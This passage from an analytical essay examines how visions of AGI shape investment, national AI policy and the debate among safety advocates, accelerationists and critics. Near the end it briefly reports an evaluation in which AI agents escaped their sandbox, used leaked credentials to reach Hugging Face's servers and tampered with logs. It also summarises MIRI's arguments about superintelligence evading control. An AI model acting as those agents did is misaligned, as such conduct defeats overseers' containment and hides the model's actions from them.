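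Revenue can't explain the early investments, however. When Microsoft became OpenAI's partner in 2019, OpenAI was avoiding building a product, so investors had to rely on research results and a picture of the future. Present revenue also doesn't explain obligations that last until 2045. Revenue best explains the spending in between, when a company with rapidly growing sales buys the capacity to serve its customers.

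Some of the industry's revenue also comes from the investment itself. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). Investors who buy Microsoft shares because of its AI sales are therefore responding partly to OpenAI's spending, some of which OpenAI's own investors have financed. Anthropic's sales to ordinary businesses are better evidence of independent demand.

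Both explanations can be true at different times. If belief in AGI paid for the models of 2020, and those models led to the products that earn money now, then earlier believers helped create the revenue that attracts investors today. That would be a self-fulfilling prophecy, at least for useful AI. To establish this, a historian would need to know how much of the early money would have come anyway from investors who wanted better translation or search and had no interest in AGI.

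### What could separate the two

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026, while Anthropic was still reporting enormous growth over the previous year. The fall is consistent with the revenue explanation, even though sales were rising, because a share price reflects expected profits over many years. An investor who cares only about money could reasonably sell on seeing slower growth, higher costs and falling prices for AI models. An investor who had lost faith in AGI would sell too, so the fall alone doesn't show why investors sold.

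The timing of price movements would be more informative. Researchers could compare how prices respond to surprises in sales with how they respond to news about AGI that has no immediate effect on sales, such as a prominent scientist's revised estimate of when it will arrive. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent after news of its third-quarter revenue. He thinks the drop was small because traders already knew that the quarter had gone badly. Investors were evidently paying attention to revenue, but one reaction isn't enough to tell what else influenced them.

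Another test is to compare companies that have similar sales, growth and costs but differ in whether they promise AGI. If revenue explains their valuations, those valuations should be similar. A consistent premium for the companies that promise AGI would suggest that the vision was attracting money. Internal investment memos would be better evidence, since they would show whether investors included AGI in their calculations.

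These tests concern why people invest. The fall in share prices could eventually help answer the separate question of whether belief also changes the chance of success. If belief strongly affects progress, lower confidence should reduce investment and then slow technical progress, which would seem to confirm the doubts. If the effect is weak, progress should continue at much the same rate.

Contracts will delay the result. Anthropic owes its suppliers more than $70 billion over the coming year, so its spending can't fall quickly even if investors lose confidence. Better evidence will come when AI companies decide whether to sign new commitments of the same size.

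## How the vision enters government policy

Unlike a company, a government can spend taxes on a vision, write it into law and enforce it on people who never wanted it. Officials wrote about AI in general for years before they wrote much about AGI, and scholars studied those earlier texts first.

### Four national AI strategies

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compares 14 official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. Bareis and Katzenbach chose documents that a sitting government had published as an AI strategy between 2016 and 2020 and that contained some measures for steering AI. They added an American document from 2021 because Joe Biden had just become president. The collection includes China's 2017 development plan, a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and a summary of a White House summit with industry. Bareis and Katzenbach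 call such documents a hybrid of policy and discourse because governments use them to allocate money and set rules while also describing the society they want.

They first read all the documents without regard to country and grouped the recurring themes, then worked out how the themes formed an argument. They were more interested in each government's reasoning for promising money than in the amount.

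All four governments told nearly the same story, which starts with the claim that AI is inevitable. Officials made this claim in two ways. Some presented AI as a break with everything before it, as President Trump did when he announced that Americans were "on the verge of new technological revolutions". Others presented it as the next achievement in a proud national history. Michael Kratsios, then a technology adviser to Trump, listed American oil and American medicine before machine learning. The two versions contradict each other, but in both, AI arrives more or less by itself.

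The governments then cited international competition to present AI as necessary as well as inevitable. The German government warned that in this phase of digitalization "the fast beat the slow". The US Department of Defense predicted that failure to adopt AI would leave the country with outdated weapons, weaker alliances and a lower standard of living. Finally, the governments admitted that nobody knew how AI would turn out, and offered to lead. Macron told his audience they could count on him, and the Chinese government promised to carry out its blueprint "with a spirit of hammering nails".

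Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the last step fits badly with the first. If AI is an unstoppable historical force, a president seems to have little left to decide. They think the inconsistency is politically useful, because leaders can ask for support in steering something they have just described as beyond anyone's control. Governments were presenting AI as a natural, unstoppable force well before Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did much the same in their essays.

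As with nuclear power, governments imagined very different societies around the same technology. The German government concentrated on manufacturing, which it branded "AI made in Germany", and promised security and efficiency along with self-determination for every citizen. Macron quoted Descartes on mastering nature and called it a moral responsibility to keep technology from becoming a form of control. The French strategy was to use AI for purposes such as early diagnosis, care in areas with few doctors, and zero-emission transport. Trump's officials imagined that free enterprise would empower the American worker once the government had removed barriers to innovation. The Chinese government wanted AI to keep society stable, with systems that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and warn the authorities early.

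The differences between the strategies are better evidence than the similarities, because the shared story may partly come from the genre. A government that publishes an AI strategy has already decided that AI is important, so it would be strange for it to write that AI was avoidable or that other countries' progress didn't matter. The genre doesn't require differences such as references to Descartes or group psychology. Testing how much the genre explains would require reading strategies for other industries, such as shipbuilding, or studying countries that chose not to publish an AI strategy.

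A strategy paper shows only what a government wants its country to imagine. In *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany, and they argue against treating any country's view of AI as uniform.

### The claim of lock-in

Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that van Lente's sequence, in which a promise becomes a requirement, applies to states. Once a government has funded research, founded organizations and set rules, politicians have staked their reputations on the future they described, and it becomes hard to turn back.

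The abstract of "Talking AI into Being" says that national AI strategies "yield a performative lock-in function". The article itself says only that dependence on the chosen path "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road", and it predicts that resistance, lawsuits and changes of government will get in the way. Its argument is theoretical, and it does not follow any program over time to see whether officials tried to leave it and failed. It also mentions a case that points against lock-in, since the United States took a substantially different approach to AI after the 2016 election.

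Katzenbach acknowledged this problem in an interview about the project, *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI* (2019), published by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, where he worked. He said that the effect of the papers' framings on policy was "hard to evaluate for now" and that the papers most probably reflected ideas already circulating in each country. If so, those earlier ideas could explain both a strategy and the spending that follows it, and the strategy's wording might have little effect of its own.

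The study concerns AI in general and predates both ChatGPT and the current debate about AGI. It mentions "general AI" only in passing, as an example of a myth that always seems about to come true. It therefore offers a method and a hypothesis for studying AGI policy, but no evidence about that policy.

### What people told the European Commission

People outside government also bring visions of AI into lawmaking. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which became the first comprehensive law on AI, and then invited comments. Onur Bakiner, a political scientist, analyzed 302 of the papers it received. Lavorgna (2024) explains in *Sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence in EU law making* that they came from AI developers, other businesses, civil society groups, academics, public authorities and concerned citizens, some of them outside the EU. Two rounds of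 consultation in 2020 had used multiple-choice surveys and open comments, but this time people could respond to a draft of the law.

Bakiner found several competing imaginaries. According to the summary of his results in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), the respondents disagreed about what AI is, how it relates to society, politics and law, how far law can or should guide a technology, and whether lawmakers should intervene in disputes among scientists and engineers. Many businesses wanted clearer definitions and as little regulation as possible, as did a few academics and non-governmental organizations. Other academics and organizations emphasized the harm AI could do and asked for bolder laws.

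Experts dispute what AGI means and how close it is, so legislators' views on how the law should handle scientific uncertainty affect when they act. A legislator who thinks the law should stay out of scientific disputes will wait for experts to agree, while one who thinks the law should protect people under uncertainty will act sooner on the same evidence.

The 302 papers don't measure European opinion, since people with a stake in the law were more likely to write one. They also can't show whose vision prevailed, because lawmakers who gave a respondent the law it asked for may have been persuaded or may have already wanted the same thing.

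Lavorgna's study of the lawmakers covered only crime and security. She coded the main drafts of the Act and two debates in the European Parliament. The Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments, mostly treated AI as a useful tool for the police once developers had fixed its technical faults. Parliament wanted to ban nearly all use of AI to identify people by their faces or bodies in public places. Both sides of the debate within Parliament described a safe society but disagreed about the threats to it. Center-right members spoke of kidnapped children and terrorists, while members on the left and among the Greens spoke of innocent people under arrest and a surveillance state.

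Fears about superhuman AI played little part in these debates. Lavorgna quotes one reference to the extinction of humanity by "sentient algorithms", but found that members worried more often about discrimination, surveillance and abuse, perhaps because the debates were about policing.

### AGI in American policy

Bareis and Katzenbach's method also applies to what governments have written about AGI and superintelligence since 2024. These newer texts vary more in authority than the old strategies did. They range from the AI Act, which binds companies, to nonbinding texts such as a commission's advice or an essay in a party journal.

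In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It described AGI as a system that would match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain. This is a more demanding standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, which covers only "most economically valuable work". The commission wanted the government to sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It did not propose a government laboratory, so the state would take part mainly as a customer.

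The comparison with the atomic bomb is part of what makes the vision persuasive. Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial in "Artificial Intelligence"*, argue that lawmakers depend on metaphors to understand AI, and that each metaphor draws attention to some features and away from others. The Manhattan Project brings to mind speed, secrecy and a single finished product, but leaves out most of what people disagree about in debates over AGI, such as what work would remain for humans. Its history also warns against assuming that a rival is close behind. American scientists pressed for the bomb partly because they feared that Germany would get one first, but Germany was far from building one.

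By 2026, the federal government was also acting as a gatekeeper for advanced AI models. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to a licensing system despite the order's disclaimer.

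A government can be both racer and gatekeeper. It may want its companies to win and also want to see what they have built before anyone else does, whether for safety or for military advantage. But American policy, at least, was not locked in, and it has changed a lot since 2018. That year Kratsios promised to remove barriers to AI "wherever and whenever we can". Eight years later, another branch of a Trump administration took an American company's best products off the market for more than two weeks.

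In September 2026, Trump talked about "super intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations, where Eisenhower had promoted the peaceful atom. The speech, which came after the June order, was a very public performance of the vision but did not by itself give it new institutional backing.

### Britain and China

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented his country as a guardian in a statement on November 30, 2026, headed *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked other nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, and warned that the world might be close to a tipping point after which AI improves itself without human direction. Burnham intends to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

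The statement follows the pattern that Bareis and Katzenbach found, in which a national leader says a great change is near, calls its outcome uncertain, and offers to manage it. The role also suits Britain. Its best-known AI developer, DeepMind, belongs to Google, so a British leader can more plausibly promise to write the rules for AI than to win the race to build it. Burnham has moved more slowly on domestic law, indicating that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

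Chinese texts call for both developing AI and guarding against its dangers. On November 3, 2026, the country's economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. That month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

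In the 2017 plan, AI was supposed to help the government monitor and steer the population. The *Qiushi* essay discusses whether people can control AI. Both concerns may well belong to the same vision, because a party that values control so highly has an obvious reason to fear a technology that might escape it. A single essay does not establish government policy, though, and the planning agency is responsible for both economic growth and safety standards.

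### General-purpose AI in the European Union

The EU's main legal category for the most capable systems is "general-purpose AI". The term sounds like AGI, but it refers to models that can do many different tasks, including some that their developers didn't foresee, and that other companies can build specialized products on. A model need not be as capable as a human at any of these tasks, so the models behind ChatGPT qualified from the start.

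The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category for general-purpose AI and placed such systems among uses with little or no risk, according to *La politica dell'intelligenza artificiale general purpose* (Corsi and d'Albergo, 2024), an Italian study of how the category entered the law. In November 2022, the Council proposed specific but fairly mild rules for these systems. Parliament went much further in June 2023 and required developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

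That November, France, Germany and Italy jointly called for mandatory self-regulation instead, and nearly wrecked the negotiations. Critics attributed this position to lobbying by the developers Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Lawmakers kept binding rules in the final Act of 2024, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Corsi and d'Albergo conclude that expectations of enormous and unknown effects led the Council and Parliament to treat these models separately, and that the idea of a risk to democracy helped negotiators agree on what they were regulating. They also stress the role of economic interests throughout.

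*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) argues that the EU's self-image as the guardian of rights and safety conceals how much it leaves to companies. The paper compares the AI Act with the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and its voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the code, a developer writes its own safety framework, defines how much systemic risk is acceptable, and releases a model only when the remaining risk meets that standard. The EU's AI Office supervises, but the developer supplies most of the documentation the office relies on.

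Oleart and Flores Moleón find that the 2019 guidelines left more room for public deliberation, and that ethical questions have since been treated as paperwork. They go too far when they call the EU's talk of "human-centric" AI "political bullshit" meant to deceive, because a close reading of the texts cannot show what the drafters intended. Their narrower point, that regulated companies help decide what counts as safe, follows from the code's terms.

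### How governments cite each other's race

The European Commission's 2025 *AI Continent Action Plan* also refers to a race in which Europe risks falling behind China and the United States. The Chinese government had already justified its 2017 plan by noting that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy. The American commission wrote in 2024 with China in mind.

Each government thus uses other governments' plans as evidence in its own. Officials respond to one another's commitments much as the competing companies van Lente describes do. Fear of superintelligence could spread in the same way. If Chinese leaders say publicly that they share this fear, a foreign government has less reason to assume that its own restraint would simply let China win.

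### The argument that AGI ends debate

The AI Now Institute, an American research group highly critical of the AI industry, thinks the promise of AGI damages policymaking. In 2025, it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal.

The institute argues that if AGI will solve the hardest problems, almost any sacrifice to build it seems justified. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centers' energy use because he thought AI was more likely than human cooperation to solve climate change. Earlier promoters of technical fixes had to explain how their product would work, but promoters of AGI can say that AGI will work out the solution. The institute also argues that if some company will build AGI anyway, regulation looks futile and governments have an excuse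 to ignore the effects of AI already in use. Technical experts then gain the authority to decide, and nurses or parents who know what AI does in a hospital or a school lose their say.

According to the institute, the American government became the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump, through investment and executive power as well as a refusal to regulate. The institute also blames people who warn of extinction for making AI look all-powerful and encouraging an arms race with China. It considers AI much weaker than its promoters claim, but the political argument doesn't depend on this, because a promise can crowd out other subjects whether or not it comes true.

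The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. The initiative aimed at broad advances in machine intelligence. Officials hoped for new weapons and feared Japanese dominance. By the institute's account, it failed on its own terms. The case shows that a government can pay for an ambitious vision of AI and get little in return, but it doesn't show that the vision silenced debate.

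### Cases where belief led to rules

The record since 2022 counts against the claim that AGI gives governments an excuse for inaction. In the EU, lawmakers who expected powerful general-purpose models to have huge effects added duties missing from the first draft of the AI Act. In the United States, officials who took frontier models seriously enough to want early access to them also forced a leading company to withdraw two of them. The institute itself attributes increasingly aggressive export controls to the same beliefs, and such controls are among the strongest interventions available to a government.

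Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists risks from losing control of a model and from models that copy themselves or train other models. These worries come from the debate about very advanced AI, and lawmakers included them in the same law as the restrictions on facial recognition. The institute could reply, and would be partly right, that the EU was regulating general-purpose AI, which is not AGI, and that Parliament justified its rules with familiar concerns such as health and rights.

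The European case also suggests that the prospect of powerful AI does not end arguments. When general-purpose models entered the negotiations, governments, companies and civil society began a new dispute that nearly defeated a law proposed more than two years earlier. Meanwhile, Members of Parliament kept fighting about police surveillance.

A weaker version of the institute's claim fits the United States better. Belief in powerful AI did not prevent regulation there, but it may have made officials more willing to regulate in secret, as governments often do when they see a matter as national security. The administration acted with little public debate. In early November 2026, according to The Information, it was still refusing to release information about the framework for examining models, so outsiders could not easily discuss which models the framework covered or what officials were looking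 for.

The British case also gives the institute's claim some support. Burnham wants a worldwide agreement on self-improving AI, while a domestic law that could cover the systems British people use now has to wait. The delay could have other causes, such as fear of driving away investment. None of these measures settles whether anyone should build superhuman AI. The American order concerns models that companies have already trained, and Burnham's proposed agreement concerns keeping AI under control. The institute's most defensible claim is therefore about which questions governments discuss. Officials who expect AGI do regulate, but they tend to regulate how it arrives rather than whether anyone should build it.

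### Cause or decoration

A government can also cite AGI to support something it would have done anyway. An official who wants new data centers in a poor region may get funding faster by mentioning superintelligence in the application. In that case, the vision affects only how the decision is worded.

Lavorgna dates the Council's text on general-purpose AI to November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success therefore cannot have caused the first European move toward special rules, although it could easily explain why Parliament wanted tougher ones the following June. Something earlier must have changed minds in the Council. One possible influence is a paper on general-purpose AI and the AI Act published in May 2022 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI. A historian could compare its wording with the Council's successive drafts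 and ask the officials who wrote them what they had read. Corsi and d'Albergo cannot trace influence this closely because they reconstruct experts' and lobbyists' visions mainly from other scholars' work.

The content of a policy can be better evidence than its date of whether belief in very powerful AI influenced it. If a law contains provisions that make sense only to someone with that belief, such as a duty to check whether a model can copy itself, the belief probably influenced at least those provisions. A ban on biased hiring software, by contrast, makes sense whether or not anyone expects AGI. By this test, a subsidy for computer chips would show little influence, even if the minister announced it with a speech about superintelligence, because governments support chips for many reasons.

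When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its models, it hurt an American company during a race with China, which officials would hardly do for the sake of rhetoric. The decision shows that they had a serious reason, but that reason may have been narrower than a vision of AGI. If tests had shown that the models could break into computer networks, for example, officials would not have needed a theory about the future to act. Internal memos could settle the matter, particularly if they showed officials rejecting a less damaging measure because they expected much more powerful systems soon.

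The commission's Manhattan Project is so far only a recommendation. If Congress funded it, researchers could compare its budget with earlier plans for AI and defense. Spending that only AGI would justify would suggest that the vision had influenced policy, while existing programs under a new title would suggest that it had changed only the wording. That wording can still bind an agency later, when legislators ask what progress it has made toward the goal it named.

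The *Qiushi* essay and the Chinese planning agency's announcement both appeared in November 2026, but that does not show that the essay influenced the announcement. Both could just as well have come from earlier discussions within the party. The standards themselves will be more useful evidence. The fear expressed in *Qiushi* has probably influenced the people who write the rules if the standards require developers to test whether a model can evade human control, but probably not if they cover only matters such as data security and illegal content.

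## Safety advocates and critics as holders of visions

The fear of losing control of AI did not originate with officials. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more capable. Researchers and campaigners have since built a field around that fear. Their opponents include people who want AI developed as fast as possible, and scholars who think talk of superhuman machines distracts from the harm AI already does. Each group has its own picture of a good future and of who should bring it about, so STS scholars can study all of them in the same way.

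### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of the three camps. For people worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, they chose *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which they call the largest and most established organization of its kind. For the "accelerationists", they chose the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The third text is the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with marginalized communities and opposes building harmful systems. They examined each text for its desired future, its view of the present social order, the role it gives science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

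MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR want very different futures. MIRI mainly wants humanity to survive. Andreessen wants unlimited growth and believes that more technology can solve any material problem. DAIR wants technology that is accountable to marginalized communities, and it considers refusing to build a harmful system worthwhile in itself. Andreessen fears a future of caution and heavy regulation, which is close to what MIRI recommends.

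The texts also differ on who is to blame for the present situation. MIRI faults AI companies and researchers for not taking the danger seriously. It expects anyone who builds a superintelligence to lose control of it, so that everyone loses. Andreessen admires entrepreneurs, treats market success as a sign of moral worth, and dismisses critics as Luddites or communists. DAIR rejects rule by technical experts and by markets. It wants the people whom researchers study to help frame the questions and be paid for their work.

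MIRI and Andreessen are closest in their views on science and technology. Both expect AI to speed up discovery enormously and to improve itself. Andreessen celebrates this, while MIRI dreads it because humans would no longer control the science. DAIR doesn't think technology has a direction of its own, and it wants community needs to guide research rather than "market demands, marketing hype, or technical possibilities".

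Oldenburg and Papyshev's main claim is that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents one future as certain unless people adopt the writer's remedy. MIRI expects catastrophe without a global halt, Andreessen expects prosperity if governments leave markets alone, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities organize against it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories narrow the policies governments consider, and they see similar assumptions in official rules. For example, the EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and a 2023 American order used the amount of computing power as a trigger for oversight. They would prefer governments to run pilot programs, keep systematic records of incidents, compensate people whom AI has harmed, and revise the rules as evidence comes in.

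The study's most serious limit is that it uses one text per group. Many people who fear extinction from AI work at AI companies and don't support a halt, but readers couldn't learn this from MIRI's text. The three texts are also different kinds of document: a policy statement, a personal polemic and a research guide. Oldenburg and Papyshev's wider account of critical scholars is inconsistent too. They write that these scholars' outlook makes governance look futile, but also that it favors regulation and helped to inform the AI Act.

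The conclusion about narrowed policy is a hypothesis. Oldenburg and Papyshev show that manifestos and laws resemble each other, but lawmakers could have taken fixed risk categories from ordinary product-safety rules. They acknowledge that they don't explain how the ideas reach policymakers and recommend interviews to find out.

### The charge of determinism

Oldenburg and Papyshev quote the manifestos freely on the first three subjects and hardly at all on determinism. MIRI's own words don't support the charge of determinism very well. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%", but only if governments fail to respond aggressively and soon. "If anyone builds ASI [artificial superintelligence], everyone dies" is also conditional. In the last part of the document, MIRI argues that people can avert the catastrophe by halting development worldwide, at least until scientists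 agree that they can build superintelligence without destroying humanity.

A technological determinist believes that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. Amodei comes close to this view when he calls powerful AI "probably inevitable". MIRI calls for a halt, so it must believe that people can still decide whether the technology arrives.

Oldenburg and Papyshev mention that MIRI sees a narrow window for action, but they still count its text as deterministic because it treats disaster as nearly certain if nobody acts. That standard is too broad, since it would also count a doctor as a determinist for telling a patient that he will die without surgery.

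A fairer criticism is that MIRI is extremely confident about what each choice will lead to. It rules out most alternatives to a halt, including a more careful developer, waiting for clearer evidence, a well-funded crash program on safety, and using weaker AI systems to help control stronger ones. Someone who thinks one of these might work can take the danger seriously and still reject the 90 percent figure. A reader who accepts the whole argument has few policies left, so the worry about narrowed choice has some force.

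Even so, the proposal is less all-or-nothing than Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest. MIRI's first priority is for governments to build an "off switch" by identifying the developers, tracking the hardware and confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could stop the work if they decided to. In testimony on openparliament.ca, MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian members of parliament that this capability would give countries the option of strict limits on the most powerful general systems without shutting down all AI development.

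The main disagreement is about whether people will be able to learn from their mistakes. Oldenburg and Papyshev want rules that improve with experience, and point out that American nuclear regulators revised theirs after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. MIRI thinks the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave people no chance to learn from it, and that testing a system that has no chance of taking over can't show what it would do if it could. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that most AI failures so far have been small and visible, which lets people improve safety before the stakes get higher. Their case against MIRI depends on whether the nuclear comparison holds, which they leave open.

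### How warnings can support the promise

Some critics argue that warnings about AGI help the people who promise it. Lee Vinsel, an STS scholar at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about a technology but judges the technology bad instead of good. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the term to AI and suggests that people who predict ruin are often "selling something".

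Roughly, the argument is that a company claims AGI is near and will be immensely powerful, and an opponent accepts both claims but adds that the result will be terrible. The public sees two hostile sides agree that AGI will be powerful and concludes that it must be true. People then turn for guidance to those who understand the technology, many of whom work for the companies building it.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that when Sam Altman and Elon Musk warn of catastrophe while building the technology, they present themselves as reluctant but indispensable guardians. He also notes that forecasts tend to put AGI five to twenty years away, close enough to justify investment but far enough away to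 postpone accountability. Meanwhile, he argues, less attention goes to warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by software, or to the moderators who view violent material all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it.

MIRI's text contains good evidence that the two sides share a premise. To show how close the danger is, it quotes a guess by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could reach the company's fourth safety level between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic associates that level with systems that can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. MIRI therefore lends credibility to Amodei's forecast even though it wants to stop companies like Anthropic. MIRI also gives experts a great deal of authority. It doubts a crash program partly because the program would have to answer only to experts who can reject bad proposals, and it thinks there are too few of them.

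The academic literature on existential risk has a similar tendency. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched two large scholarly databases, found 233 entries and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers. Most treated AI as a self-contained agent that keeps getting more capable, and almost none discussed the chips, money and politics its development depends on. Many offered numbers instead. One proposed 5 percent as the highest acceptable risk, and another suggested that one kind of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures sound objective and make the people who produce them seem able to calculate the future.

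That is a reasonable warning about false precision, but the sample leaves out much of the debate. Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, though they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They would have excluded MIRI's statement, which does discuss hardware because MIRI's plan depends on governments being able to track it.

Bareis and colleagues also say that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the center of American policy. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's study, however, Andreessen is the leading opponent of that agenda. A theory that groups him with MIRI because both talk about very powerful AI would leave out one of the main political fights over the technology.

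### Metaphors and missing pathways

The shared premise may come partly from the words used to describe AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that panic over rogue machines "is matched only by the utopian hype", and that both depend on words that make software sound like a mind. He gives the example of an evaluation in which AI agents got past the barriers around their test environment, used leaked credentials to reach the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and tampered with logs. Reports described "rogue agency" and a "sandbox breakout", terms that suggest a prisoner's escape.

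The reports would be more accurate without the metaphors, but the problem would remain, because software did enter another company's servers. MIRI's argument also relies less on human-like minds than Sinha's criticism might suggest. MIRI defines goal-oriented behavior as persistently changing the world toward a particular outcome, and its main example is Stockfish, a chess program that nobody thinks has feelings about winning.

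In a podcast that accompanies the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI friend or foe?* (2024), Jasanoff complained instead that people link AI with extinction but offer "very little specificity about the pathways". She wondered whether they imagined AI taking over nuclear arsenals, or humans gradually losing the capacity to think. She found the promises of AI much more specific, and this "imbalance in the imagination" troubled her.

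MIRI would accept part of this. It gives several reasons why a superintelligence might destroy humanity, such as competition for resources, but says that predicting the details "seems impossible today". It compares this to playing a much stronger chess program, where a player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison explains how a vague prediction could be justified, but the vagueness also leaves outsiders little to check along the way. The deep hype that Belsunces Gonçalves found in the promises has the same problem.

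O'Sullivan thinks that fear of superintelligence dominates public debate, but Jasanoff also said that talk of promise tends to drown out talk of fear, at least in America, and that society prefers to invest in accelerators rather than brakes. If she is right, discouraging warnings could leave the promoters with even less opposition. She was speaking in a conversation, however, and neither scholar measured how much attention each side gets.

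O'Sullivan's concern about distraction also depends on attention being scarce. *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) supports this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". Agar and Vilaça fear that Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, uses up worry that climate change deserves. But one worry can lead to another. Someone who fears superintelligence at first may learn how little oversight AI companies have and begin to care about surveillance at work. European lawmakers addressed loss of control and facial recognition in the same law.

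### AI safety as a community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It traces the community's ideas largely to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who will live in the far future.

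Ahmed and colleagues use a hypothetical computer science student to illustrate how someone might join the AI safety community. She wants to use her skills ethically, joins a student group that reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and starts following online forums. She then takes a job building language models at a technology company and, in her spare time, reads papers from the forums on how to make the models safer. Eventually she realizes that the same community is influencing governments and the press.

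The study examines four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each tends to reinforce the others. A forecast that AGI is near, for instance, makes a safety career look urgent, and people in such careers produce more research and forecasts. Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also helped, paying for many of the community's projects in 2022 through his foundation's Future Fund. His exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community survived, which suggests it didn't depend on a single donor.

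Ahmed and colleagues think that anyone evaluating the community's claims has to understand this culture. Understanding it certainly helps in finding weak points, because if researchers mostly read and reward one another, they may miss objections that outsiders would raise. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. But other fields also have journals, prizes and career advice, so having them doesn't show that AI safety researchers are mistaken.

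The study helps explain why advocates and builders sound alike. They often come from the same community, whose members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organizations. The student in the example could stay at her company because she thinks careful people should build AGI, or leave to campaign against it. Either way, the community would have given her the same beliefs about AGI.

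### Whether a shared premise means a shared goal

People can agree on a fact and want opposite things. An oil company and a climate campaigner may agree that a field holds a billion barrels, and the campaigner wants the oil left in the ground because there is so much of it.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) takes human-level AGI seriously but worries that it will concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions. He thinks fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed this danger. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporate power, hosted a panel in 2026 on AI as an existential threat. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) treated this as a descent into "doomerism", which makes sense for people who reject the premise that AI is such a threat. But Sanders has no obvious wish to make AI companies look indispensable,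 so his interest in the threat counts against the idea that talk of extinction must serve those companies.

MIRI and O'Sullivan even agree in their criticism of the companies' safety efforts. O'Sullivan calls Anthropic's emphasis on safety "elaborate safety theatre", and MIRI writes that industry efforts on the control of superintelligence often seem to serve as a "fig leaf to ward off regulation". O'Sullivan also suggests that developers might have to prove their systems safe before release and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. MIRI wants much stricter measures of this kind.

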